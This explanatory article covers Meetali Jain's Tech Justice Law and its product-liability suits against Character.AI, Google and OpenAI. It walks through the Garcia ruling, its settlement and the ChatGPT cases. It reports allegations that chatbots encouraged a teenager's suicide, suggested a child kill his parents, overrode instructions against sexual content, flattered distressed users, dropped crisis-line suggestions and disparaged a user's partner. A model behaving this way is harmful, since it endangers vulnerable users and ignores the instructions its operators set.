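# Meetali Jain and the Tech Justice Law Project's lawsuits over chatbot harm

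## Who Meetali Jain is and how her organisation brings cases

Meetali Jain is a lawyer and the director of Tech Justice Law (TJL), a small US nonprofit that sues technology companies on behalf of people who hold them responsible for injuries and deaths. She founded it in 2023 as the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP). Its best-known cases concern AI chatbots. The earliest of these, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, began in October 2024 and was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to invented characters on the app, died by suicide. The companies settled in January 2026. Since August 2025, TJL has also represented plaintiffs alongside other legal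 teams in more than a dozen suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

No jury has heard any of these cases, so their accounts of what a chatbot did to a person remain allegations. The cases rely on an old legal idea that a company that designs and sells a dangerous product should pay for the injuries it causes. Jain came to that idea after a career in human rights law and some frustrating years of trying to get hate speech taken off Facebook.

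### From human rights law to suing technology companies

Jain's first clients were people the US government detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and accused of terrorism, including at Guantanamo Bay. She also organised in South Asian and Muslim communities facing surveillance and racial profiling. According to her biography in Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*, she has also worked at two US law firms and the Centre for Applied Legal Studies in South Africa, clerked for a federal judge in California and for Justice Yvonne Mokgoro of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and taught human rights and constitutional law in both countries.

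In *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain*, a December 2025 podcast interview with the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, Jain said she had become a technology litigator "accidentally". The 2016 US presidential election drew her attention to online disinformation, and from 2017 she worked on it at Avaaz, a global campaigning group. In 2018 and 2019 she and her colleagues documented hate speech on Facebook against Rohingya and other Muslims in the Indian state of Assam, fearing a repeat of the genocide in Myanmar. They sent the company spreadsheets of posts. She recalled that Facebook would take down perhaps a third of them, and it offered the small team a role as a "trusted partner" in moderating content. Jain thought the offer ridiculous, coming from one of the richest companies in the world. She concluded that chasing posts one at a time was hopeless and that the place to intervene was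 in how companies design their systems, which is also the reasoning behind the chatbot suits.

In 2021 she joined Reset Tech, where she worked mainly on US technology law and policy. She told the Global Centre that industry lobbyists defeated bills under presidents of either party, and that when a bill did pass, someone immediately challenged it in court as unconstitutional. Industry groups have won a number of those challenges, so money was not the only problem. She reasoned that somebody should concentrate on the courts, since they were likely to have the last word anyway.

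Jain planned for TJLP to support suits that private lawyers and state attorneys general had already filed, by finding them experts and writing amicus briefs, in which an outsider to a case gives the court information or argument. She did not intend TJLP to bring its own cases, at least not so soon. Then, in May 2024, Garcia emailed her. Jain told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that she had never heard of Character.AI and still thought of chatbots as clumsy customer-service tools. A youth organisation had to explain to her what its members' friends were using. But in Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), she said that within minutes of phoning Garcia she recognised the case she had been waiting for. She had expected generative AI to harm a child, but did not know which product would be involved. Other lawyers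 had turned down the case, and Jain told TIME's *Meetali Jain* (2026) that she believes they assumed a judge would dismiss it.

### A small office with larger partners

As of October 2026, TJL's team page listed seven people, including Jain. Three are experienced lawyers, and the others are a legal fellow who finished law school in May 2026, a legal assistant, an operations director and a communications consultant. TJL has a board of three and six outside advisers, including the lawyer Carrie Goldberg and Ravi Iyer of the Neely Center at the University of Southern California. TJL hired its first legal fellow in August 2025, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Welcomes Inaugural Legal Fellow Maddy Batt* (2025). The organisation began using the shorter name in early 2026, though some of its announcements still use the old one.

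Demand for TJL's help is out of proportion to the size of its staff. In an interview for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), Jain estimated that around 250 people had approached TJL since Garcia did, about suicide and self-harm, emotional dependence, lost sleep and delusions that they attribute to chatbots. Roughly 80% were men. These people chose to contact a lawyer, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such harm is among all users.

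The project's funders are harder to identify. In 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project's *Donate Now* page described TJLP as a legal initiative of Campaign for Accountability, a tax-exempt watchdog group in Washington. Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $4.4 million in grants to the parent group between 2020 and 2024, with the New Venture Fund, the Open Society Institute and the Omidyar Network Fund as the largest donors. Much of that money predates TJLP, and TJLP is not named in any of the listed grants. Reset Tech, Jain's former employer, gave $300,000 in 2024, but that grant is listed as support for research, not for TJLP's lawsuits.

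TJL nearly always files with others, because its team of seven could not run more than a dozen cases against OpenAI alone. Its most frequent partner is the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to bring product liability claims against technology companies. SMVLC therefore had the legal theory before chatbots became the target. The two worked together in *Garcia* and again on seven suits against OpenAI, which Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced on a single day in November 2025. The trial firm Susman Godfrey joined them for a suit in June 2026. A Yale Law School clinic, where supervised students work on technology cases, is co-counsel in a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson. Nelson was a young man who died of an overdose after taking what Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* calls medical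 advice from ChatGPT. Edelson PC, a class-action firm, acts with TJL for the parents of Adam Raine, the first family to sue OpenAI over a suicide, and McKool Smith has represented families suing Character Technologies.

These firms also bring cases without TJL. Edelson PC (2026), for instance, filed seven suits against OpenAI in April 2026 over a school shooting in British Columbia. In its press releases, TJL names its partners side by side and does not explain who pays for experts or who would lead a trial. Firms of this kind usually advance the costs of a case and take a share of whatever the client recovers. Jain told TIME, "I really see us as storytellers," and TJL's distinctive contribution seems to lie before and outside the litigation, in hearing from families, testing the chatbots, and taking the cases to legislators, regulators and the press.

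The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative technology, was the lawyers' expert consultant in *Garcia*. In its *Litigation Case Study*, CHT reports briefing the legal team on how Character.AI works and researching whether other users ran into the same dangers as Garcia's son. It also helped with publicity and presented the case to policy audiences, including the European Commission. Because CHT took part in the case, its accounts of it, including the podcast in which it interviewed Jain about two weeks after the filing, come from the plaintiff's side.

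TJL's other work includes a class action, brought with the firm Tycko & Zavareei for the Consumer Federation of America, that accuses Meta of profiting from scam advertising. TJL also worked with the Knight-Georgetown Institute and the Neely Center on *Designing Technology Remedies*, a report on what courts might order companies to change.

### The law, with a heater as the example

Suppose a company sells an electric heater without a switch that cuts the power if it tips over. One falls against a curtain, the house burns down and a man dies. His family can sue the maker on several grounds at once, and each requires a different kind of proof.

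A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. The family must show that the maker owed its customers reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused the fire. Their best evidence is probably inside the company, such as a test the engineers skipped or a memo the managers ignored. The complaints against OpenAI make this kind of claim when they allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week.

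Under strict liability, the maker's conduct doesn't matter. Even if it ran every test known to the trade, it owes compensation if the heater was defective and the defect caused the death. The usual justification is that the maker could have changed the design and the buyer could not, and that the maker can spread the cost of accidents across the price of every heater it sells.

The case then depends on whether the heater was "defective". A wire that a worker leaves loose is a manufacturing defect, which may affect only that heater. The missing switch is a design defect, because every heater lacks it. California courts allow two ways of proving a design defect. The family can show that the heater was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the court can weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, in which case a cheap, safer alternative counts heavily. Plaintiffs in the chatbot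 cases have to find the equivalent of the missing switch. When it announced the November 2025 suits, Tech Justice Law Project alleged that OpenAI was able to interrupt dangerous conversations, direct users to crisis services and flag messages for human review, but chose not to. CHT's research on other users mattered because a pattern of terrible conversations suggests a fault in the design, while a single one might be a freak event.

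A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the maker told people. If the maker knew or should have known that the heater could set fire to fabric a metre away, and printed no warning on the box, the family has a claim even if the heater could not have been built any better. Jain's account of Garcia fits this ground well. Jain told Center for Humane Technology that Garcia had warned her son about sextortion and online predators, but had never thought that the platform itself might be the danger.

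A wrongful death claim is a statutory right that lets close relatives sue for their own losses from the death, but they still have to prove negligence or a defect. A separate claim covers what the person who died could have sued for had they lived. Zane Shamblin's parents, whose suit is one of the seven November cases, are therefore suing OpenAI both "individually" and as his "successors-in-interest".

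On each of these grounds, the family must also prove causation, which is harder with a chatbot than with a heater that starts a house fire. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. Jain concedes that other things may have been going on in the life of Garcia's son. The product need not be the only cause, but a jury would have to find that it was a substantial one and that the harm was foreseeable.

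### Why plaintiffs call software a product

Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services. If an electrician gives a family bad advice about where to put a heater, they have to prove he was careless. Information has mostly fallen outside product law too. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms sued the publisher of the guidebook they had relied on, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The same court remarked that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product, and plaintiffs have relied on that distinction between ideas and software ever since.

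They argue that a company builds a chatbot, markets it and distributes it to millions of people, much as the heater company does. Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, described *Garcia* as asserting that AI is a product and that programming choices affect what happens to users. TJL also compares chatbots to people, arguing in *Ensuring AI Safety* that conduct that would be illegal or dangerous if a human did it should not escape the law because software did it. Bergman has likewise compared ChatGPT to an unlicensed doctor. The comparison is persuasive, but it fits poorly with the product theory, since patients who sue doctors normally have to prove negligence. The lawyers can use both comparisons by pleading negligence and strict liability together.

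Calling the chatbot a product also helps against two defences that could end a case before anyone examines the facts. One is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. If a stranger on a web forum recommends drying laundry on the heater, the family cannot sue the forum over the post. They can still sue the heater's maker over the missing switch, because that is a flaw in the product's design. The statute fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI is a little less clear-cut because its users create many of the characters. Carlton responds that users supply only a name, a picture and some general instructions, and Jain says that when her team instructed characters not to be sexual, the model overrode the instruction within minutes.

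The First Amendment protects speech against the government, including courts that award damages. If a magazine had printed the laundry tip, its publisher would very likely have a constitutional defence. FIRE, a free-speech group that sides with the company on this point, says in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. A missing switch is clearly not speech, but with a chatbot the injury comes through words, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that their complaint is about the design that produced them. The two defences also conflict, because the more firmly a company insists that the output is its own protected speech, the harder it is to say that somebody else supplied it.

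Companies usually raise these defences in a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. In California's state courts, where TJL has brought most of its OpenAI suits, the equivalent is called a demurrer. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the company would then have broken the law. For the heater, that means assuming there was no switch and that the fire started at the curtain. If the judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Neither fact has been proven at that point, and the company can contest everything again before and during a trial.

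A trial judge's denial of a motion to dismiss does not settle the law. Other courts need not follow it, and as FIRE points out, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal it immediately. In *Garcia*, the judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties settled before a jury or a higher court could consider the question.

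## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the claims, the ruling and the settlement

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and when he died by suicide in February 2024. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounted his mother's account of those ten months in her *Order* (2025), taking it as true because the case was at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. Some of the conversations were sexual. He quit the basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and attributed his troubles to social media. Moments before his death, he asked the character what would happen if he "came home" right away, and the reply encouraged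 him to.

Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She also sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, but dropped it from the case at a hearing in April 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violations of Florida's consumer protection statute. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss all the claims, arguing mainly that the app is not a product and that the First Amendment protects its output. Conway's ruling does not rely on Section 230.

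### Is the app a product?

The legal text that Florida's courts follow on strict liability gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Garcia's lawyers called this an "all or nothing" approach, since an app can have some features of a service and many of a product.

Conway started from the usual rule that ideas and words are not products, which favours Character Technologies. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring the player who stabbed her son. She lost her product claim because the alleged harm came from what the game expressed. Courts have split over social media. One California judge thought Facebook was closer to a service than a product, while another let product claims proceed against particular functions of several platforms. In the most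 useful Florida precedent for Garcia, a man hit by a Lyft driver argued that the ride-hailing company's app was defective because it distracted drivers. The trial court held that the app was a product for that claim, which concerned a fault in the app and not the information it displayed.

Garcia's complaint objected to both the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and its design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent material. Its designers had given the characters human mannerisms, including stutters, filler sounds like "uhm" and an ellipsis that imitated typing. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather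 than ideas or expressions within the app".

The missing age check fits this rule well because Garcia's lawyers could describe it to a jury without quoting any conversations. The characters' mannerisms, such as stuttering, fit less well because they consist of text. At trial, someone would have had to determine how much of the harm came from the design and how much from what the characters expressed, and Conway did not explain how to do that.

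Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that an app's design can't be separated from its expression. He considers the design part of the developer's expression, and he says that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. He would therefore confine product liability to physical goods. He also argues that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, which would mean that an app can't be defective for lacking them. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages, although the case did not involve chatbots.

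The Lyft case is Conway's best answer to the rest. The court in that case could fairly easily separate a distracting interface from the information it displayed. That separation is harder with a chatbot, because conversation is nearly all it provides, and Goldman's objection is strongest against the claims about human mannerisms.

### Is the output speech?

If the First Amendment defence had succeeded, it would have ended every claim. Conway described the defendants as relying on their users' right to receive speech rather than their own right to publish it. Goldman thinks this helps them, because a company that avoids calling itself the publisher of a chatbot's words can still deny being the publisher if someone sues it for defamation.

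Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. People in court can usually assert only their own rights, but the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it stopped her from serving, and Conway thought the company was in a similar position.

Character Technologies still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared Character.AI to video games and social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that they had to explain how Character.AI resembled those media. In her account, speech has to express something, and the defendants had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, generates a chatbot's text.)

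Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies' decisions to remove posts. Barrett thought that an algorithm simply implements a human choice when its owners have decided to exclude a message. She was less sure about a platform that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of that AI tool, so she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech "at this stage".

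The ruling left open whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech. Jain's Tech Justice Law Project went further in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), published the same day, which listed among the ruling's takeaways that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway never held that, and the company could have raised the defence again after discovery, with evidence about how it trained the model.

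Conway's use of Barrett's opinion drew the sharpest criticism. The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) points out that Barrett was writing about editorial decisions over other people's posts, whereas Character.AI generates new words. It was also odd for Conway to ask whether a human speaker had made a choice, since she had just allowed the company to rely on the rights of listeners. Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a similar point in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). They cited a 1965 case in which Justice William Brennan saw no need to decide whether a foreign government had a right to send propaganda, because Americans had a right to receive it.

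Conway's reasoning contains the partial reply that a right to receive speech only helps if there is speech to receive. This holds if words count as speech only when there is a human choice behind them, but she cited no binding authority for that premise. Garcia's lawyers had argued for a test of expressive intent. Conway accepted the defendants' point that this test comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, but she inferred from those cases that ordinary speech must be expressive too.

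FIRE (2025) argued that a chatbot's output involves plenty of human choice. Developers select the training material and adjust the model until it produces the kind of output they want, and users steer it further with what they type. FIRE could quote Garcia's own complaint, which alleged that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character. The two digital rights groups added that developers have never needed to foresee each sentence a chatbot produces. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the rules that generated the early chatbot ELIZA's responses, though he could not have known everything it would produce.

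FIRE also warned that if Conway was right to doubt that a chatbot's output is speech, a government could forbid AI systems to criticize officials or to mention the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. It added that no one could sue over a chatbot's defamatory falsehoods, since defamation requires a statement. FIRE thought the order also conflicted with older rulings that protect other media. In one, from 1979, a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television violence had led a boy to commit violence himself.

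Neither Conway nor Garcia's lawyers fully answered these warnings. Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports that Conway rejected four outside briefs on the request for an appeal as unhelpful. The critics probably have the better argument on the narrow question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. Goldman calls stringing words together the literal definition of speech, and it is hard to see what else a conversation with a fictional queen could be. But the company might have won that point and still faced a trial. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation took no position on who should win, and accepted that a chatbot's output can be protected speech without ruling out liability for it. Evidence that Character Technologies had carefully shaped the output would also have helped Garcia prove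 that the company designed the behaviour she was suing over.

### How Google came to be a defendant

Google did not run Character.AI, so to hold Google liable, Garcia had to link its technology to her son's death. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. By Garcia's account, they wanted to release it in 2021 and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. The company still encouraged them both to keep working on the technology. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to form Character Technologies.

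In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the start-up with cloud computing, including the specialised processors that ran its model, and received a convertible note, which is debt that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google rehired both founders, and by January 2026 Shazeer was helping to lead work on its Gemini model, according to Fortune (2026). The licence came just over five months after Sewell's death, so it can't have contributed to it and matters mostly as evidence of how close the two companies were.

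Garcia's first theory treated Google as a component part manufacturer, a company that supplies part of someone else's finished product. Under the test the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied, such a company is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

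Conway reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. She compared this to an earlier case in which a generic drug maker had copied a brand-name drug's label. The brand-name companies had not supplied a part of the generic drug just because its maker reused their text.

But Garcia also claimed that the model underneath Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its development. Conway cited the cloud deal as Google's participation in the design, since Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors. Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its humanlike manner led Sewell to ascribe too much meaning to its text, much as Google employees had feared. Conway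 found that these allegations, if true, satisfied the test.

Goldman worries that on this reasoning any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for what they make with it. Developers might respond by keeping their models to themselves, which would concentrate the industry further. Conway's distinction between public technology and a contributed component, along with her emphasis on Google's involvement in the integration, only partly addresses this concern. A supplier whose component is itself defective can be liable even if it took no part in the integration, and plaintiffs will argue that a model's humanlike manner is such a defect.

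A Google spokesperson rejected the whole account, saying in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer Matthew Bergman called the ruling historic but acknowledged that the court "did not pick winners or losers".

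Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. This claim required her to allege that Character Technologies acted wrongfully, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google substantially assisted it. Carelessness about the danger does not count as knowledge. For instance, a bank that overlooks suspicious activity in a customer's account has not aided the customer's fraud.

Conway inferred Google's knowledge from its internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. On the question of assistance, she distinguished the case from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an attack by the Islamic State, which had used their platforms on the same terms as everyone else. Conway wrote that Google's cloud services, by contrast, were available only to sophisticated customers and that Google had tailored them to Character Technologies'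 needs.

The inference about knowledge looks like the weaker of the two, because the 2021 research on LaMDA shows what Google knew about LaMDA rather than about Character.AI. Goldman notes that either company may have fixed the problems before the app reached Sewell, and that Conway could not consider evidence of such fixes on a motion to dismiss. Discovery would have tested the inference, since Google's files would show whether anyone there had looked at Character.AI itself.

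### What else survived

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires outrageous conduct, which in Florida typically involves offensive physical contact, and everything here happened through a screen. The alleged conduct was also aimed at Sewell, and Garcia was not present to witness it.

The negligence claim survived on one of two grounds. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company owed Sewell a special duty because it controlled the app, and that it had created a foreseeable risk of harm. Conway found no authority for the special duty, since Florida courts impose a duty to prevent suicide on those who take custody of a person, such as hospitals. She accepted the second argument under a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. On the facts alleged, releasing the app had created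 such a risk.

Garcia's failure-to-warn claim went ahead because she alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. Her consumer protection claim, which concerned characters that insisted they were real people, also went ahead. Goldman objects that a character's lines are part of the entertainment, not a marketing claim. The complaint also cited a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for someone under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether text messages could violate it, so Conway left that question for later.

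Conway also put off deciding whether a Florida court had power over the two founders. Garcia argued that they had controlled Character Technologies so completely that the court should treat them and the company as one. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. One did so in August 2025, and Garcia was still opposing him in December, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

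### No appeal, and then a settlement

Character Technologies and Google each asked for permission to appeal before trial. A court can grant this when a debatable question of law controls the case and an early answer might shorten it. FIRE argued that the speech question was purely one of law and that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It cited a 1997 decision on Section 230 that hundreds of courts later followed. According to Mealey's *Family* (2025), Garcia's lawyers responded that the question might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but that answering it would do little to advance the case.

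Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025. She reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeal court reversed her, and that the appeal judges would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", a phrase quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants had settled four other cases, in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms.

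Two families filed another of TJL's suits, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, in Texas in December 2024. TJL alleges that characters on the app encouraged one child, J.F., to harm himself, and suggested that killing his parents was a justified response to limits on his screen time. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), his mother, A.F., told a Senate subcommittee that she was the second person in the country to bring a product liability suit against an AI company. Her case never produced a ruling like Conway's. In April 2025 a judge sent the claims to arbitration, a private alternative to court, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that one child's claims returned to court that October, after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause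 did not cover them.

It is unclear whether the *Garcia* settlement is final. The court closed the case in January and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court extended the deadline in April, according to a footnote in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026), a June ruling that rejected a law firm's claim to part of the fees. The footnote does not mention a completed deal.

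On the day Conway ruled, Jain told the Center for Humane Technology that the decision "sets a new precedent for legal accountability". Lawyers can cite it, and other judges may find it persuasive. But trial judges have to follow only the courts above them, and the federal appeals court for Florida never considered the case, so even another judge in Conway's district could reach the opposite conclusion. In California, where TJL has brought most of its suits against OpenAI, judges also apply California law on what counts as a product and who owes a duty of care.

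## The lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT

Unlike Character.AI, ChatGPT is a general assistant, and several of the people in the suits against OpenAI first used it for schoolwork or computer problems. Their families allege that its design turned it into a confidant. In November 2025, TJL and SMVLC petitioned the California courts to handle eight of the suits together. According to that petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), all eight concern GPT-4o and deaths or injuries from April 2025 onward.

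### What the plaintiffs call defects

Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, her lawyers object first to GPT-4o's memory, which saves details from one conversation for use in later ones. OpenAI introduced the feature in September 2024 and switched it on by default. The lawyers allege that the feature built a psychiatric profile of Alice and made the chatbot seem irreplaceable. In May 2025, for instance, the chatbot gave Alice relationship advice that drew on her earlier remarks about feeling unloved.

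They say that the model's human-like manner, with phrases such as "I understand", led Alice to trust it as she would a friend or a therapist. Because it tended to agree with and flatter the user, it rarely challenged her when her thinking became distorted. It also ended its replies by inviting her to keep talking, even when she was in crisis.

The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have intervened, because its moderation system scores every message for risk as the user sends it. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents alleged that OpenAI uses the technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

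Most of these features are useful to somebody. People like a chatbot that remembers what they are working on and answers warmly, and a jury weighing the design's risks against its benefits would have to count that in OpenAI's favour. The lack of any cut-off in a crisis is probably closest to the heater's missing switch. The claims about warmth and flattery are harder to separate from the chatbot's words, as with the characters' mannerisms in *Garcia*.

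The plaintiffs also criticize OpenAI's safety testing. Carrier's lawyers allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present a competing model on 14 May. They say that testing then took one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. They rely partly on a Financial Times article in which someone who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months.

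If true, this is good evidence of carelessness, but it happened more than a year before Alice's death in July 2025. Her mother's own lawyers say that ChatGPT kept answering Alice appropriately throughout 2024, after the rushed launch, and that later updates changed its behaviour. The testing of those updates probably matters more to her case than the week in May 2024.

### From design to remedy in Carrier

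Alice Carrier was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school. She began using ChatGPT in November 2023 for technical problems. In March 2024 she asked it how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and it recommended a helpline, therapy and talking to someone she trusted.

GPT-4o became Alice's default model that May. Her mother's lawyers trace the change in its behaviour to updates in November 2024, January 2025 and especially late April 2025, when OpenAI released a version so agreeable that the company withdrew it about a week later. OpenAI admitted that this version had tended to give "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. The lawyers allege that the replies Alice received remained that way, as OpenAI kept updating the model until the summer.

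By their count, Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025, and OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. When she objected to GPT-4o's suggestion that she call a crisis line, it dropped the suggestion and criticised such services. When she wrote that she saw no way out, it replied that it would probably feel the same in her position. After she and her partner argued, it portrayed her partner as selfish and uncaring. Alice died on 2 July 2025, hours after her last exchange with GPT-4o.

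Some facts in the complaint help OpenAI. GPT-4o gave Alice the number of a crisis service the day before she died, and it once wrote that it would not help her die. The argument with her partner had also caused her distress, and OpenAI had no part in starting it.

Carrier brings seven claims. Four allege design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. She also sues for her own losses and for what Alice suffered before her death. The remaining claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop unlawful practices. Her lawyers say OpenAI encouraged suicide, which is a felony in California if done deliberately, and practised psychology without a licence.

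Besides damages, Carrier wants a court order that would change ChatGPT for everyone. OpenAI would have to end a conversation automatically when a user discusses self-harm or suicide methods, build in refusals that users cannot get around, warn about psychological dependency and submit to quarterly audits. Her lawyers also want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Alice and other vulnerable users. The automatic cut-off is the most debatable demand. It would have stopped the exchanges that Carrier blames for her daughter's death, but depending on how OpenAI built it, it might also have stopped the helpful reply of March 2024, and a person in crisis could take the cut-off as a rejection.

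### The filings

TJL had filed at least 14 suits against OpenAI by the end of October 2026, all in California's state courts.

| Filed | Case | Alleged harm | TJL's co-counsel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | *Raine* | Suicide of Adam Raine, 16 | Edelson PC | Coordinated; TJL has left the case |
| 6 November 2025 | *Shamblin* | Suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23 | SMVLC, Lanier Law Firm | Coordinated |
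| 6 November 2025 | *Lacey* | Suicide of Amaurie Lacey, 17 | SMVLC | Coordinated |
| 6 November 2025 | *Enneking* | Suicide of Joshua Enneking | SMVLC | Coordinated |
| 6 November 2025 | *Fox* | Delusions and suicide of Joe Ceccanti, 48 | SMVLC | Coordinated |
| 6 November 2025 | *Irwin* | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | SMVLC | Coordinated |
| 6 November 2025 | *Madden* | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | SMVLC | Coordinated |
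| 6 November 2025 | *Brooks* | Delusions | SMVLC | Coordinated |
| 12 May 2026 | *Turner-Scott* | Fatal overdose of Sam Nelson, 19 | SMVLC, Yale Law School clinic | Filed in San Francisco |
| 11 June 2026 | *Carrier* | Suicide of Alice Carrier, 24 | SMVLC, Susman Godfrey | Filed in San Francisco |
| 22 July 2026 | *Winters* | Near-fatal blood clot after medical advice | SMVLC, Temple University institute | Filed in San Francisco |
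| 14 October 2026 | *Habib* | Suicide of Mathias Habib, 15 | SMVLC | Expected to join the coordinated cases |
| 14 October 2026 | *Hill* | Psychosis | McKool Smith | Expected to join the coordinated cases |
| 14 October 2026 | *Works* | Psychosis | McKool Smith | Expected to join the coordinated cases |

TJL helped to investigate and write the Raine complaint, but by November 2025 Edelson PC was handling the case alone. TJL's part in a fifteenth suit, *Gates*, is unconfirmed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, credit TJL and its partners with four suits filed on 14 October, including one by James Gates, but Tech Justice Law's (2026) announcement two days later names only Habib, Hill and Works. Bernard and Hendrix also count a dozen earlier TJL suits, one more than the table shows.

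### How the claims change with the injury

In four of the November cases over suicides, the families also claim negligence per se, which allows a court to presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide, and Zane Shamblin's parents also cite the manslaughter statute. The word "deliberately" is an obstacle because the families have to attribute intent to a company whose software generated the words.

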